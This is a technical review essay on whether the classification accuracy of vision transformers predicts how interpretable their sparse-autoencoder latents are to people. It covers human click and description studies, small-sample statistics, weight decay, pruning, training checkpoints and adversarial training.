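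The nine models' accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, ranged from about 60 to 85 percent. Participants chose correctly about 80 percent of the time for every model, and no model did better than GoogLeNet, which was nearly a decade old. When computer-generated images replaced the example photographs, scores were lower and declined as ImageNet accuracy rose. The 80 percent figure is inflated because the two new images were the most and least activating in the dataset. When Zimmermann and colleagues used slightly less extreme images for two of the models, participants' performance dropped sharply.

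Testing people is expensive, so Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, built an automated version of the test, which let them score many more models. Its scores correlate well with the human ones. The Brendel Group's summary of the results, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, reports that a model's average score is negatively correlated with its ImageNet accuracy.

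In this test, though, participants can often pick the right image by elimination, without knowing what the unit detects. If the images that barely excite a unit all show corn, and one of the two new images shows corn, the answer is the other one. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on two of the nine models, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32. It replaced the strongly exciting examples with images from the middle of the unit's range, which carry almost no information about the unit. Participants should then have done no better than chance, but they chose correctly 60.0 percent of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6 percent for ViT-B/32.

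ResNet-50 originally scored higher than ViT-B/32, 83 percent against 80. Measured from these new baselines, ResNet-50 is 23 points up and ViT-B/32 about 26, so the ranking reverses. But the reversal depends on the method of correction. ResNet-50 could gain at most 40 points over its baseline and ViT-B/32 could gain 46, and as a share of those possible gains they are nearly level, at 58 and 57 percent. A three-point difference on this test therefore can't rank two models, and the same problem may affect the automated version, which imitates the same task.

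### Six models and the features people saw

Colin and colleagues then designed a test with no second image to rule out, and applied it to SAE latents. They compared six vision transformers, networks that cut a photograph into small square patches and compute a vector for each patch. Two, ViT-S and ViT-B, were trained on labelled photographs. The other four are foundation models. CLIP and SigLIP were trained on captioned images, and DINOv2 and DINOv3 on images alone. ViT-S is smaller, with 384 numbers per vector, while the other five have 768.

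For each model, they trained a TopK SAE on the last layer's patch vectors from about 1.28 million ImageNet photographs. Each SAE had ten times as many latents as the layer had dimensions (3,840 for ViT-S and 7,680 for the rest) and kept 38 of them active per patch. They also trained a linear probe on each frozen network to predict the ImageNet class, and used it to measure accuracy and to help choose which latents to show people.

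To choose the latents, the researchers took one photograph from each of 559 broad categories that cover the ImageNet classes. For each photograph and model, they picked the three latents that mattered most to the probe's prediction, measured by multiplying each latent's activation by the effect that a small change in it has on the class score. They skipped latents active on more than 10 percent of patches. This gave 1,677 trials per model. Some latents were picked for several photographs, so the number of different latents ranged from 545 for CLIP to 1,305 for ViT-B.

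People therefore judged all six models on the same photographs and on latents with a similar role. The scores describe only the latents that matter for naming ImageNet objects, which may be easier or harder to interpret than the SAE's other latents. The researchers tested many latents with few trials each because, in a pilot on 80 DINOv2 neurons, testing more units made a model's average more stable than testing each unit more often.

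For each latent, participants saw a synthetic image generated to activate it, nine photographs that activated it strongly, and a heatmap for each photograph showing where the latent responded. The heatmaps came from RISE, a method that hides random parts of an image many times and records how the activation changes. About 440 people took part. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from the 377 who passed checks on practice trials, attention and time taken.

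### Clicking and describing

In the localizability test, a participant saw a new photograph and clicked where the latent should respond. The score starts from p, the share of pixels in that photograph's heatmap with a lower value than the clicked one. Raw shares aren't comparable between latents, since a latent may respond to one small spot or to half the image. So Colin and colleagues also calculated p_μ, the share of pixels below the heatmap's average value, and rescaled:

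s = 0.5 · p / p_μ  if p < p_μ

s = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − p_μ) / (1 − p_μ)  otherwise

If 70 percent of a heatmap's pixels lie below its average value, a click on a pixel higher than 94 percent of the others scores 0.5 + 0.5 · 0.24/0.30 = 0.9, and a click on one higher than 35 percent scores 0.25. A click on a pixel with exactly the average value always scores 0.5, which Colin and colleagues define as chance.

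However, random clicking averages 0.75 − 0.5 · p_μ on a heatmap, not always 0.5. That is 0.40 in this example, and it falls further as the activation gets more concentrated, so the scores are only approximately on a common scale. The error probably puts the models with the most concentrated features at a disadvantage. Those models still scored highest, so it is unlikely to have created their lead. Participants may also click on the main object out of habit. Showing them uninformative examples, as in the control for the older test, would measure how many points that habit adds.

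In the semanticity test, which used about 300 latents per model, participants described a latent in a short sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The test produced two scores. Plausibility is the average similarity, measured with a version of CLIP, between the description and crops around the strongest response in each of the nine photographs. It ranged from 0.13 to 0.35, while descriptions paired with another latent's images average 0.19. Agreement is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same latent, measured with a language model that turns sentences into vectors.

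The table gives the median human scores and the SAEs' explained variance from Colin and colleagues. The probe accuracies come from a conference abstract on the same six models, Colin, Oliver and Serre, in *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*

| Model | Probe accuracy on ImageNet (%) | Localizability (%) | Plausibility | Agreement | Explained variance of the SAE |
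|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 78.2 | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 0.71 |
| ViT-B | 78.9 | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 0.72 |
| CLIP | 78.2 | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 0.73 |
| SigLIP | 80.0 | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 0.90 |
| DINOv3 | 83.9 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 0.82 |
| DINOv2 | 84.0 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 0.80 |

ViT-B beat all four foundation models of its size on all three human measures. Participants' confidence predicted their success poorly. They were most confident about DINOv2's latents, although DINOv2 came last on localizability and agreement.

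The evidence that people find ViT-B's latents easier to understand than DINOv2's or SigLIP's is strong, but the evidence for its advantage over DINOv3 is weaker. Colin and colleagues rescored the same clicks against heatmaps from a different method, HSIC. ViT-B stayed first, but its lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S dropped from second place to fourth, behind DINOv3 and CLIP. DINOv2 and SigLIP were still at the bottom. The researchers also rescored the descriptions with six other encoders. Among the five larger models, ViT-B always came first and SigLIP last, but CLIP ranked ahead of both DINO models with the original encoder and behind both with BLIP.

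Random variation in the SAEs explains little of this. When the researchers trained a second SAE on each model and kept only latents that reappeared in it, no model's localizability changed by more than 3.3 points. DINOv2 had the highest share of latents that reappeared, 84 percent, and the lowest localizability.

### Accuracy and the human scores

Colin and colleagues report negative correlations between ImageNet accuracy and the human scores for localizability (−0.48, p = 0.33), plausibility (−0.60, p = 0.21) and agreement (−0.48, p = 0.33). None is statistically significant. They conclude that capability and interpretability are largely independent.

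Pairs of models with similar accuracy give simpler evidence. SigLIP's probe accuracy is 1.8 points above CLIP's, but its localizability score is about 8 points lower. Colin and colleagues treat both SigLIP and DINOv2 as matching CLIP on accuracy, and DINOv2 has a similar localizability gap, but it is 5.8 points more accurate than CLIP. The closest match for DINOv2 is DINOv3. DINOv2 has an accuracy of 84.0 percent and a localizability score of 71.0, while DINOv3 has 83.9 percent and 79.6.

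ViT-B and CLIP also have similar accuracy, at 78.9 and 78.2 percent, but their localizability scores are 86.0 and 79.7 percent. ViT-S and CLIP are equally accurate and have nearly equal scores. Because two equally accurate models can differ by 8 points in localizability when all six fall within a 15-point range, accuracy alone is a weak guide to the score.

The evidence for a gap between DINOv2 and DINOv3 is mixed. *Does Human-Alignment Benefit Interpretability?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026), a smaller study by the same group, compared the two models with 119 participants and found scores of 71.2 for DINOv2 and 78.1 for DINOv3. That gap wasn't statistically significant once the analysis allowed for differences between participants and between photographs. In the larger study, though, the gap was still 7.5 points when the researchers switched to HSIC heatmaps.

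Two other tasks gave similar results. In segmentation, the model labels every pixel of a scene (as street, wall or tree, for example), and the score is the average overlap between the predicted and true regions. Segmentation scores had correlations of −0.54, −0.77 and −0.69 with the three human measures, with p-values from 0.07 to 0.27. The correlations for perceptual grouping, which tests whether a model can identify which patches belong to the same object, were 0.12, 0.09 and −0.12.

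### What six models can establish

The study's 13,400 responses make it fairly certain that people did better with ViT-B's latents than with SigLIP's. But the correlations with accuracy are based on only six points, one per model.

With only six models, a correlation has to be large to be statistically significant. A rank correlation compares only the order of the models on two measures, and six models can be ordered in 720 ways. If accuracy and interpretability were unrelated, every order would be equally likely. A correlation of at least 0.89 in either direction would occur in 24 of the orders (3.3 percent), and one of at least 0.83, the next possible value down, in 42 (5.8 percent). To be significant at the 5 percent level in a two-sided test, a rank correlation must therefore be at least about 0.89. A Pearson correlation, which also uses the size of the differences, must be at least about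 0.81.

Few real relationships in this field are that strong. If the true correlation across all vision transformers were −0.6, a study of six models would detect it only about a quarter of the time. A non-significant result was therefore likely whether or not accuracy matters.

The −0.48 correlation is also stronger when computed from ranks. Colin and colleagues label their figures as rank correlations, but the scores in the table reproduce −0.48 and −0.60 only as Pearson correlations. The rank correlations with accuracy are −0.75 for localizability, −0.72 for plausibility and −0.41 for agreement. About 11 percent of random orderings would give a correlation with localizability as strong as −0.75, so it isn't significant either, though it is hard to describe as independence.

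This result is also not solid evidence that accurate models are harder to interpret. CLIP and DINOv3 differ by a tenth of a point in localizability, and swapping their ranks changes the rank correlation from −0.75 to −0.55. With the HSIC heatmaps, the rank correlation is −0.23. For the Pearson correlation of −0.48, the usual approximation gives a 95 percent interval from about −0.93 to 0.54. The data are compatible with a strong negative relation, no relation, or a modest positive one, but they count against a strong positive relation, in which better classifiers reliably have clearer features.

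The tendency toward a negative relationship matches the automated scores for neurons, but the two results may have different causes. If more accurate networks pack features more densely, their neurons should respond to more unrelated things, and an SAE might partly undo this. An earlier human study, *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026), found that tests on neurons can hide differences between models because superposition affects some models more than others. A trend across neurons therefore may not hold for SAE latents.

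Accuracy is also confounded with training method in this sample. The two models trained on labels are among the least accurate and have the highest localizability, so if label training improves localizability, higher accuracy would appear to reduce it. The two effects can't be separated with only six models. Four of the five larger models are also foundation models, and Colin and colleagues leave open whether the gap would persist at larger sizes.

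### Explained variance gives a different ranking

Explained variance ranks the six models in nearly the opposite order to localizability, with a rank correlation of −0.77 between the two. SigLIP's SAE explains the most variance, at 0.90, followed by DINOv3's at 0.82 and DINOv2's at 0.80. The SAEs for ViT-B and ViT-S, whose latents people located best, explain only 0.72 and 0.71.

Across these models, accuracy has a rank correlation of 0.67 with explained variance and −0.75 with localizability. More accurate networks therefore appear somewhat easier to decompose when judged by reconstruction, but harder when judged by people. Neither correlation is significant, and explained variance can be high because a few directions dominate the activations, regardless of what the latents mean. Still, the two measures disagree enough that a claim about accuracy and decomposability means little unless it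 specifies the measure.

Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found a similar mismatch using an automated interpretability score. They trained SAEs on DINOv2, SigLIP and a supervised ViT, using three image collections and three SAE designs. Explained variance was at least 0.89 in all 27 combinations. To compute the score, they cut each image into a four-by-four grid and had a captioning model describe each square. A language model then read the captions, guessed what a latent responds to, and predicted its activation on other images. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. In a small check with 16 people, it correlated with human performance at 0.62. Explained variance was at most moderately correlated with the score.

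Their results also show that the SAE's design can change which network scores highest. With a standard ReLU design, SigLIP had the highest average score, 0.32 against 0.28 for DINOv2 and 0.17 for the ViT. With matching pursuit, which picks latents one at a time, SigLIP had the lowest, 0.29 against 0.39 for DINOv2 and 0.36 for the ViT. The ReLU SAEs were hardly sparse, with about half their latents active on each patch, while the matching pursuit SAEs had under 1 percent active. The matching pursuit SAEs are much closer to Colin and colleagues' setup, where 38 of 7,680 latents are active, but the resulting ranking only partly matches the one from their participants. SigLIP scores below a supervised ViT in both studies, but DINOv2 scores slightly above the ViT with matching pursuit and below it with the participants.

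The results also depend on the number of latents. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, trained SAEs of several sizes on CLIP and DINOv2. They made pairs of images that differ in one labelled attribute, such as a bird whose belly changes from plain to striped, and checked whether the latents matched to that attribute switched on or off with the change. Larger SAEs matched the labels better overall but tended to respond less reliably to the change, and moderate sizes gave the best balance. Colin and colleagues used a tenfold expansion throughout, which may be near the best size for one model and well above it for another.

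### Concentrated activations and human categories

Colin and colleagues found two properties that might explain the human scores if accuracy doesn't: how local a latent's response is, and how closely the model agrees with people about which things are broadly alike.

Locality measures how concentrated a heatmap is. For a heatmap x with n pixels, they use the Hoyer measure:

H = (√n − ‖x‖₁/‖x‖₂) / (√n − 1)

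H is 0 when every pixel has the same value and 1 when a single pixel holds all the activation. If k pixels are equally active and the rest are zero, the ratio of norms is √k. In a 224 by 224 pixel image, a latent equally active across a quarter of the pixels and zero elsewhere has H = (224 − 112)/223, or about 0.50, and one active across 1 percent has H of about 0.90. Averaged over each model's latents, locality correlated with localizability at 0.91, with plausibility at 0.99 and with agreement at 0.82.

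A plausible reason is that a concentrated response points to a particular thing, such as an ear or a wheel rim, while a diffuse one leaves the participant to guess what a large region has in common. But the locality figures and the click scores come from the same kind of heatmap, so any quirk of RISE would affect both. The plausibility score uses crops around the heatmap's peak, which could also favor concentrated latents, although scoring whole images gave nearly the same order of models. Zimmermann and colleagues found no reliable link between how localised an individual neuron's response was and how well people understood it. Both findings could be true, because the new one compares averages over whole models rather than individual neurons.

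The other candidate was a model's agreement with people about which of three images is the odd one out. Some sets of images test broad categories, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider than like grass, and others test fine differences between similar images. Agreement on the broad judgements in the THINGS dataset correlated with the three human measures at 0.84 to 0.85, while agreement on the fine judgements in NIGHTS correlated at −0.33 to −0.47. A second dataset of broad judgements gave weaker correlations of 0.60 to 0.71, none of them significant.

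These positive results come from the same six models as the negative ones. The rank correlation between agreement on broad categories and localizability is 0.77, about as strong as the negative correlation between accuracy and localizability, and neither is significant. Colin and colleagues also report 27 correlations in their main analysis, so one or two would probably pass a 5 percent test by chance. Only the correlation between locality and plausibility remains significant after correcting for 27 tests. It would be inconsistent to accept agreement on broad categories as a predictor of interpretability and dismiss accuracy as unrelated.

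An experiment that changes one model is more informative than a correlation across six. In their smaller study, Colin and colleagues tested a version of DINOv2 that other researchers had fine-tuned to match human judgements in NIGHTS. Localizability rose from 71.2 percent in the original to 86.8 percent, a clearly significant difference, while ImageNet probe accuracy fell from 84 to 77 percent. The tuned model is less accurate than any of the six in the table, but people located its features as well as ViT-B's.

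The same network design therefore became easier for people to interpret as it became worse at classification. Its features also became more concentrated, which fits the locality explanation, so the tuning may have helped mainly by making the features more local. The result fits less well with the claim that only broad agreement matters, since NIGHTS contains the fine judgements that didn't predict interpretability across the six models.

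DINOv3 suggests that a model can be more localizable without being less accurate. Its training explicitly encourages local features, and it matches DINOv2's accuracy with a higher localizability score. But the two models also differ in training data and scale, so the result can't be attributed to the training for local features alone.

### Whether ImageNet photographs favor ImageNet models

Almost every step of the comparison used ImageNet. The SAEs were trained on its photographs, the probes predicted its classes, and the 559 photographs that determined which latents people saw came from it. ViT-S and ViT-B had been trained to sort this kind of picture into these same classes, while the foundation models had been trained on much broader collections.

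This could help the supervised models in two ways. Training a network only to name ImageNet objects may encourage it to form features for their parts, which participants would look for in a photograph with one central object. A foundation model also has to represent things that are rare in ImageNet, such as written text or crowded scenes. Training its SAE on ImageNet alone would cover only a small part of what the network can represent, and the latents may suit that part badly.

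Each model was judged only on latents that helped to classify ImageNet photographs, which counts somewhat against this explanation. So does an older study, in which Zimmermann and colleagues tested versions of ResNet-50 and ViT-B trained on ImageNet and CLIP versions trained on 400 million captioned images. People did about equally well with the ImageNet and CLIP versions, even though all the test images came from ImageNet. That study used neurons and the flawed two-image test, so it can't rule out a smaller advantage for the ImageNet-trained versions.

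Repeating the clicking test on photographs unlike ImageNet, such as street scenes or medical images, with SAEs trained on those photographs, would show whether ViT-B's lead comes from the network itself. If the lead vanished, the original results partly measured how well each model's training matched the test pictures. ImageNet accuracy has a similar problem, because a model can also score higher by suiting that particular collection of images.

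## One vision transformer design trained in different ways

Colin and colleagues' six transformers differed in training data, training objective and sometimes size, so a gap between any two of them could have several causes. Other researchers keep the architecture fixed and, for example, change an optimiser setting, add a term to the loss, prune the finished network, use adversarial training (training on images altered to cause mistakes), or train for longer. If accuracy predicted decomposability, versions of one network that classify equally well should be about equally easy for an SAE to decompose.

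### Weight decay

Weight decay is a training setting that keeps a network's weights small. With AdamW, a common optimiser for transformers, each training step shrinks every weight slightly and then applies the update u that reduces the loss:

w ← (1 − ηλ)·w − η·u

Here η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.01, a weight that gets no gradient from the data loses a hundred-thousandth of its size per step and shrinks to 37 percent of its original size after 100,000 steps. With λ = 0.1, it shrinks to almost zero in the same number of steps. Weights stay large under strong decay only if they keep helping to reduce the loss.

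In *Weight Decay Shapes Representation Geometry*, a 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning paper, researchers trained ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, 64 times on traffic-sign images with varied training settings. Weight decay influenced the SAEs more than any other setting. When it was below about 0.01, the SAEs kept reusing the same small set of latents, and above that they used a diverse set. Across the 64 models, SAEs with more monosemantic latents and fewer dead ones also scored better on loss recovered in the deep layers.

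These three measures may agree mainly because of the models below the threshold. An SAE that uses the same few latents for every image will have many dead latents, and the latents it uses will respond to unrelated images. The study's abstract doesn't report whether the measures still agree among models well above 0.01.

The abstract doesn't give accuracies either, so it is unclear whether the 64 models classified traffic signs equally well. One reason to doubt it is that in *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* (2026), small vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs, quickly lost accuracy when weight decay was too strong.

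A difference in accuracy would also affect loss recovered. A less accurate classifier usually has a higher ordinary loss, closer to its loss with the layer zeroed, so the same increase in loss from the SAE gives it a lower score.

Weight decay can change a network's internals without stopping it from learning its task. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) reports training a simple network five times at each of three weight decays, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. All 15 runs generalised to test items. By the end of training, the effective rank of the first weight matrix (roughly, the number of directions it uses) was 71 at the weakest decay, 99 at the middle value and 116 at the strongest, out of a possible 128. At decays of 0.3 and above, the weights shrank to almost nothing and test accuracy stayed at chance.

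Stronger weight decay doesn't always make a network use more directions, though. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) cites earlier work in which effective rank fell as weight decay rose. In its own vision transformers, trained with weight decays from 0.05 to 0.6, the weight directions that respond to memorised images separated more sharply from the rest as decay increased, with a jump near 0.3. In *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (2026), strong decay made rows of a small transformer's attention weights align. Any of these changes could affect an SAE, but none of the three studies trained one.

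The threshold near 0.01 could also come from the SAEs. Weak decay may let a large constant offset build up in the activations, and Simon and colleagues traced one kind of collapse to such offsets. If that is the cause here, centring the activations might remove much of the collapse without any change to the classifier. The abstract doesn't mention centring.

The threshold probably depends on the training recipe. The shrinkage per step is ηλ, so a weight decay of 0.01 has ten times the effect at a learning rate of 0.01 as at 0.001. Common recipes for vision transformers use a weight decay above 0.01. The original vision transformer used 0.3, and two of the studies below used 0.05. If the threshold is similar for larger models, most published ones were trained with enough weight decay for SAEs to use diverse latents, and weight decay would explain little of the difference between them.

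### A penalty that changes accuracy and sparsity together

Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026), in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, did report accuracies. They trained ViT-S on 100 ImageNet classes. They arranged some of the network's units on a grid and added a penalty to the loss for differences between the weights of neighbouring units:

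L = L_CE + α Σ ‖w_i − w_j‖²

L_CE is the usual classification loss, the sum runs over pairs of neighbours, and α sets the strength of the penalty. They trained three networks at each of three values of α, then trained an SAE on a middle layer of each network.

| Penalty α | Accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes (%) | Active latents per token | Dead latents (%) | Monosemanticity of neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
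| 0 | 61.2 | 1,274 | 0.2 | 0.234 |
| 0.1 | 61.4 | 1,306 | not reliably changed | 0.235 |
| 1 | 59.6 | 1,134 | 3.8 | 0.236 |

Monosemanticity here means how unevenly a neuron's activation is spread over the 100 classes, from 0 (perfectly even) to 1 (all on one class). The penalty barely changed monosemanticity, but it did reorganise the network. Without the penalty, the 16 neurons that responded most to a class had 1.68 times as much effect on the network's output as 16 random neurons, and with the strongest penalty they had 2.79 times as much.

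At α = 1 the SAE used 11 percent fewer latents per token, which could mean that the network had less superposition, but the network was also 1.6 points less accurate. Across all nine networks, more accurate networks used more latents, and accuracy explained 72 percent of the variance in the number of active latents. Two of the three strongly penalised networks used fewer latents than the regression on accuracy predicts, as Ranka and colleagues point out, but the third used more. The regression can't separate the effect of less superposition from that of lower accuracy, because the same three networks supply most of the variation in both accuracy and sparsity. Ranka and colleagues therefore call for a test with matched accuracies.

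In the paper's own data, only the networks with α = 0 and α = 0.1 have nearly equal accuracy. They differ by 0.2 points, and their numbers of active latents differ by 2.6 percent, which wasn't statistically significant. This fits the idea that equally accurate versions decompose alike, but the penalty at α = 0.1 was only a tenth as strong as the one that had an effect.

The paper's sparsity figures of 1,100 or more active latents per token don't match the TopK SAE it describes, which has k = 32 and so can have at most 32 active. The figures probably come from SAEs with an L1 penalty, like those in its appendix. Such SAEs aren't really sparse, since over half of their 2,048 latents are active on each token.

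### Pruning and fine-tuning a trained model

Pruning sets most of a trained network's weights to zero, usually with little loss of accuracy, and some researchers hope it also makes the network easier to understand. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) tests whether it does, using DeiT-III, a vision transformer trained on labelled ImageNet photographs. The paper's main pruning method, Wanda, scores each weight by multiplying its size by the typical size of the activation it acts on, then removes the lowest-scoring weights. The pruned networks are then trained for two more passes through the data to recover accuracy.

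This fine-tuning changes a network even without pruning, so Zhang also fine-tuned an unpruned copy in the same way. The SAEs had 24,576 latents, with 128 active on average. They were trained on the last layer's class token, the vector the network uses to produce its answer.

| Version of DeiT-III | Accuracy on ImageNet (%) | Explained variance of the SAE (%) | Dead latents (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
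| Original | 83.7 | 99.25 | 85.9 |
| Fine-tuned only | 81.6 | 96.14 | 75.5 |
| 10% of weights removed, fine-tuned | 81.5 | 95.96 | 75.0 |
| 30% removed, fine-tuned | 81.7 | 96.04 | 75.2 |
| 50% removed, fine-tuned | 81.6 | 95.39 | 73.0 |
| 70% removed, fine-tuned | 80.4 | 94.06 | 68.3 |

Accuracy has a Pearson correlation of 0.99 with each of the two SAE measures, but the measures point to different networks as easier to decompose. The original network's SAE has the most faithful reconstruction but also the most dead latents. It leaves 0.75 percent of the variance unexplained and has about 3,500 live latents, compared with 5.94 percent and about 7,800 for the most heavily pruned network's SAE.

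The correlation also depends almost entirely on the first and last rows. The four networks in between are within 0.2 points of each other in accuracy, and two with the same accuracy, 81.6 percent, have the highest and lowest explained variance of the four. All six networks also descend from one original, so accuracy partly measures how far training has moved each of them from it. Anything else that changes with that distance will correlate with accuracy too.

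The share of dead latents is a poor measure of decomposition quality here. It varied even between layers of the original network, which has a single accuracy. At the last layer 14.1 percent of latents were live, but at an early layer only 0.07 percent were, or about 17 latents. Those few latents reconstructed the early class token almost perfectly, presumably because it hardly varies from image to image. Training the last layer's SAE on all the image's tokens instead of only the class token cut the share of dead latents from 86 to 37 percent.

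Zhang also measured how well latents separate classes. A latent's discriminability for a class is the probability that it activates more strongly on a random image of that class than on a random image of another class, or one minus that probability if it is below 0.5. Scores therefore range from 0.5 to 1. Averaged over the latents most active on each class, discriminability was 0.687 for the original network, 0.673 after fine-tuning and 0.661 after pruning 70 percent of the weights. The three networks rank in the same order by accuracy. On another measure, the fine-tuned network's latents looked better than the original's because they responded to fewer classes.

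The agreement with accuracy is also fragile. Zhang repeated the test on DeiT-B, an earlier model of the same size. Pruning again lowered the discriminability of latents, but fine-tuning, which had lowered it in DeiT-III, raised it by about the same amount.

Accuracy and interpretability diverge most clearly in individual neurons. The fine-tuned DeiT-III had an accuracy of 81.6 percent and an average neuron discriminability of 0.773. Removing 90 percent of its weights lowered accuracy to 61.5 percent but left neuron discriminability almost unchanged at 0.774. A much gentler fine-tuning of the original lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points but reduced neuron discriminability from 0.853 to 0.798. Zhang didn't report SAE scores for the network with 90 percent of its weights removed, so the comparison can't be repeated for latents.

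### Separating the model from the fit of its SAE

Zhang warns that the SAEs of pruned networks reconstruct their activations less well, so differences between latents mix the model with the fit of its SAE. The same problem affects every comparison between networks that trains a new SAE for each one. Let Q(M) be the highest explained variance that any SAE of a given size and sparsity could reach on network M, and let g(M) be the amount by which the SAE someone actually trained falls short. The measured score is q(M) = Q(M) − g(M), and the gap between two networks is

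q(A) − q(B) = [Q(A) − Q(B)] − [g(A) − g(B)]

Only the first bracket describes the networks. The second depends on how well one training recipe happens to suit each network, and nobody can observe it directly because Q is unknown.

Zhang trained a second SAE on the original network and got the same discriminability, 0.687. That rules out a lucky random seed, but both SAEs used the same training recipe, so they would share any systematic shortfall. There is some reason to suspect one, because Zhang tuned the number of latents and the sparsity only on the original network, then used the same values for all the others. Zhang also didn't normalise the activations, so the small L1 penalty would shrink latents proportionally more in a network with smaller activations.

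However, the original network's score hardly depends on these choices. Raising the number of active latents from 128 to 256 increased explained variance by only 0.23 points, and reducing it to 32 lowered explained variance by 0.57 points. The gap between the original and fine-tuned networks is 3.1 points, so part of it is probably real, although the fine-tuned network might gain more from a different setting than the original did.

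Training every SAE for the same length of time doesn't guarantee an equal fit. Filus and Pokuciński tracked monosemanticity during SAE training and found that it develops differently for different base models, so at a fixed epoch one SAE can be further along than another. Weight decay on the SAE itself can matter too. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, penalising the SAE's weights made its latents much more consistent between seeds on the same images of handwritten digits.

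In *ViSAEBench*, Gohil, Sheng and Feng trained 60 SAEs with different settings on five versions of ViT-B, each pretrained differently, to estimate how much the pretraining method matters. The choice of network explained over 60 percent of the variance on five of seven measures, and over 90 percent on three. SAE settings mattered more than the network only for reconstruction error. Latents from the masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in hidden parts of an image, showed no more spatial structure than chance at any setting, while latents from the other four networks all had strong spatial structure.

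Most measures differ more between networks than between reasonable SAE settings. The exception is reconstruction, the measure on which Zhang's networks differed most clearly. Gohil and colleagues also found that reconstruction error diverged substantially from how well the SAE preserved performance on downstream tasks, and they advise against comparing vision SAEs on reconstruction error alone. Their analysis can't fully separate the effects of the network from those of the SAE, because a flaw shared by all the settings they tried would be mistaken for a property of the network.

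Another approach is to train one SAE and keep it fixed while the network changes. Duan (2026) did this with language models in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, rounding their weights to fewer bits and using the same text throughout. Rounding Gemma-2-2B to 7 bits improved its perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text, by 5.6 percent, but 18.7 percent of the active latents no longer closely followed their original activations. At 6 bits, perplexity was 4 percent worse and 48.7 percent of latents had degraded.

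A frozen SAE removes differences in fit between training runs, but it measures how much the altered network still resembles the original. If rounding had only rotated the network's features slightly, a new SAE might decompose it just as well, even though the frozen one would still show damage. So Duan's result is good evidence that similar performance doesn't guarantee similar features, but weak evidence about which version is easier to decompose.

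### One model over 300 epochs

Checkpoints from a single training run can help test whether accuracy predicts SAE quality, because accuracy rises a great deal while the architecture and data stay the same. In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) trained a ViT-Tiny on ImageNet for 300 epochs and fitted SAEs with 960 latents to the class token at each layer of many checkpoints. They report accuracy only for the finished network, 72.55 percent, so their results can't be used to plot accuracy against SAE quality. But a network with random weights classifies only about 0.1 percent of images correctly when there are 1,000 classes, so the early checkpoints must have been much less accurate.

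To follow features over time, they combined a frozen SAE with newly trained ones. A frozen SAE can miss a feature that has rotated or split, and a new SAE may fail to learn it, so they used whichever gave the stronger match. They also sorted latents by the images that activate them, counting a latent as class-specific if its second-strongest class activated it less than half as much as its strongest.

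| Epoch | Live latents | Class-specific | Share class-specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 825 | 70 | 8% |
| 100 | 959 | 259 | 27% |
| 200 | 1,308 | 401 | 31% |
| 300 | 1,406 | 461 | 33% |

The totals exceed the 960 latents of a single SAE, so they must combine several layers. The number of live latents and the share that are class-specific both grew throughout training, and most of the growth in the share came in the first 100 epochs. By these two measures, the network became easier to decompose as it learned. However, a network trained to name classes has to separate them somewhere, so the class-specific share measures something close to accuracy. A person would easily understand a latent for wheels, but it lowers the share because wheels appear in many classes.

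By contrast, the SAEs' reconstruction error on test images was higher later in training and in deeper layers, which Järve and colleagues suggest could be because the representations become more complex. A simpler explanation may be that they report squared error, not explained variance. If an early network's class tokens are nearly the same for every image, an SAE can achieve a low squared error without finding much structure. They also stopped training each SAE after 150 epochs, before it had fully converged, and note that stronger claims would need several seeds.

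The number of latents matters too. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, latents in the deeper layers tended to respond to many classes. With a version of the data that has ten broad classes, latents in the earlier layers did so instead. Järve and colleagues think the likely reason is that 960 latents are too few to have one for each of 1,000 classes. If so, the ImageNet result reflects the size of the SAE as much as the network.

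Many features were also easiest to detect in deep layers early in training and in shallower layers later. Where this shift was strongest, it averaged about 2.5 layers. Two networks with the same design and accuracy could therefore hold the same feature at different depths. If so, comparing only layer 8 of each would show a difference in decomposability that might disappear if several layers were compared.

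## Image classifiers trained to resist adversarial attack

Most of the networks in the previous comparisons were within a few points of each other in accuracy. Adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist inputs altered to fool it, can reduce an image classifier's accuracy by a third. In the best-known experiment, SAEs reconstructed the activations of the least accurate networks best.

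### How adversarial training works and what it costs

An adversarial example is an input changed so slightly that a person wouldn't notice, but in a way that makes a network give the wrong answer. A photograph of a pig with a faint noise pattern added still looks like a pig, but the network labels it an airliner. To find the pattern, an attacker computes how the network's loss depends on each pixel, moves the image a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and repeats. If the total change δ exceeds a maximum length ε, the attacker shrinks it back to ε.

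Adversarial training runs this attack on the training images and teaches the network to label the altered versions correctly. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, write the objective as

min_θ E [ max_{‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε} L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

where x is an image, y its label, θ the network's weights and L the classification loss. The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training. With ε = 0 there is no attack. Salman and colleagues used three attack steps per image, so each weight update took roughly four times the usual computation.

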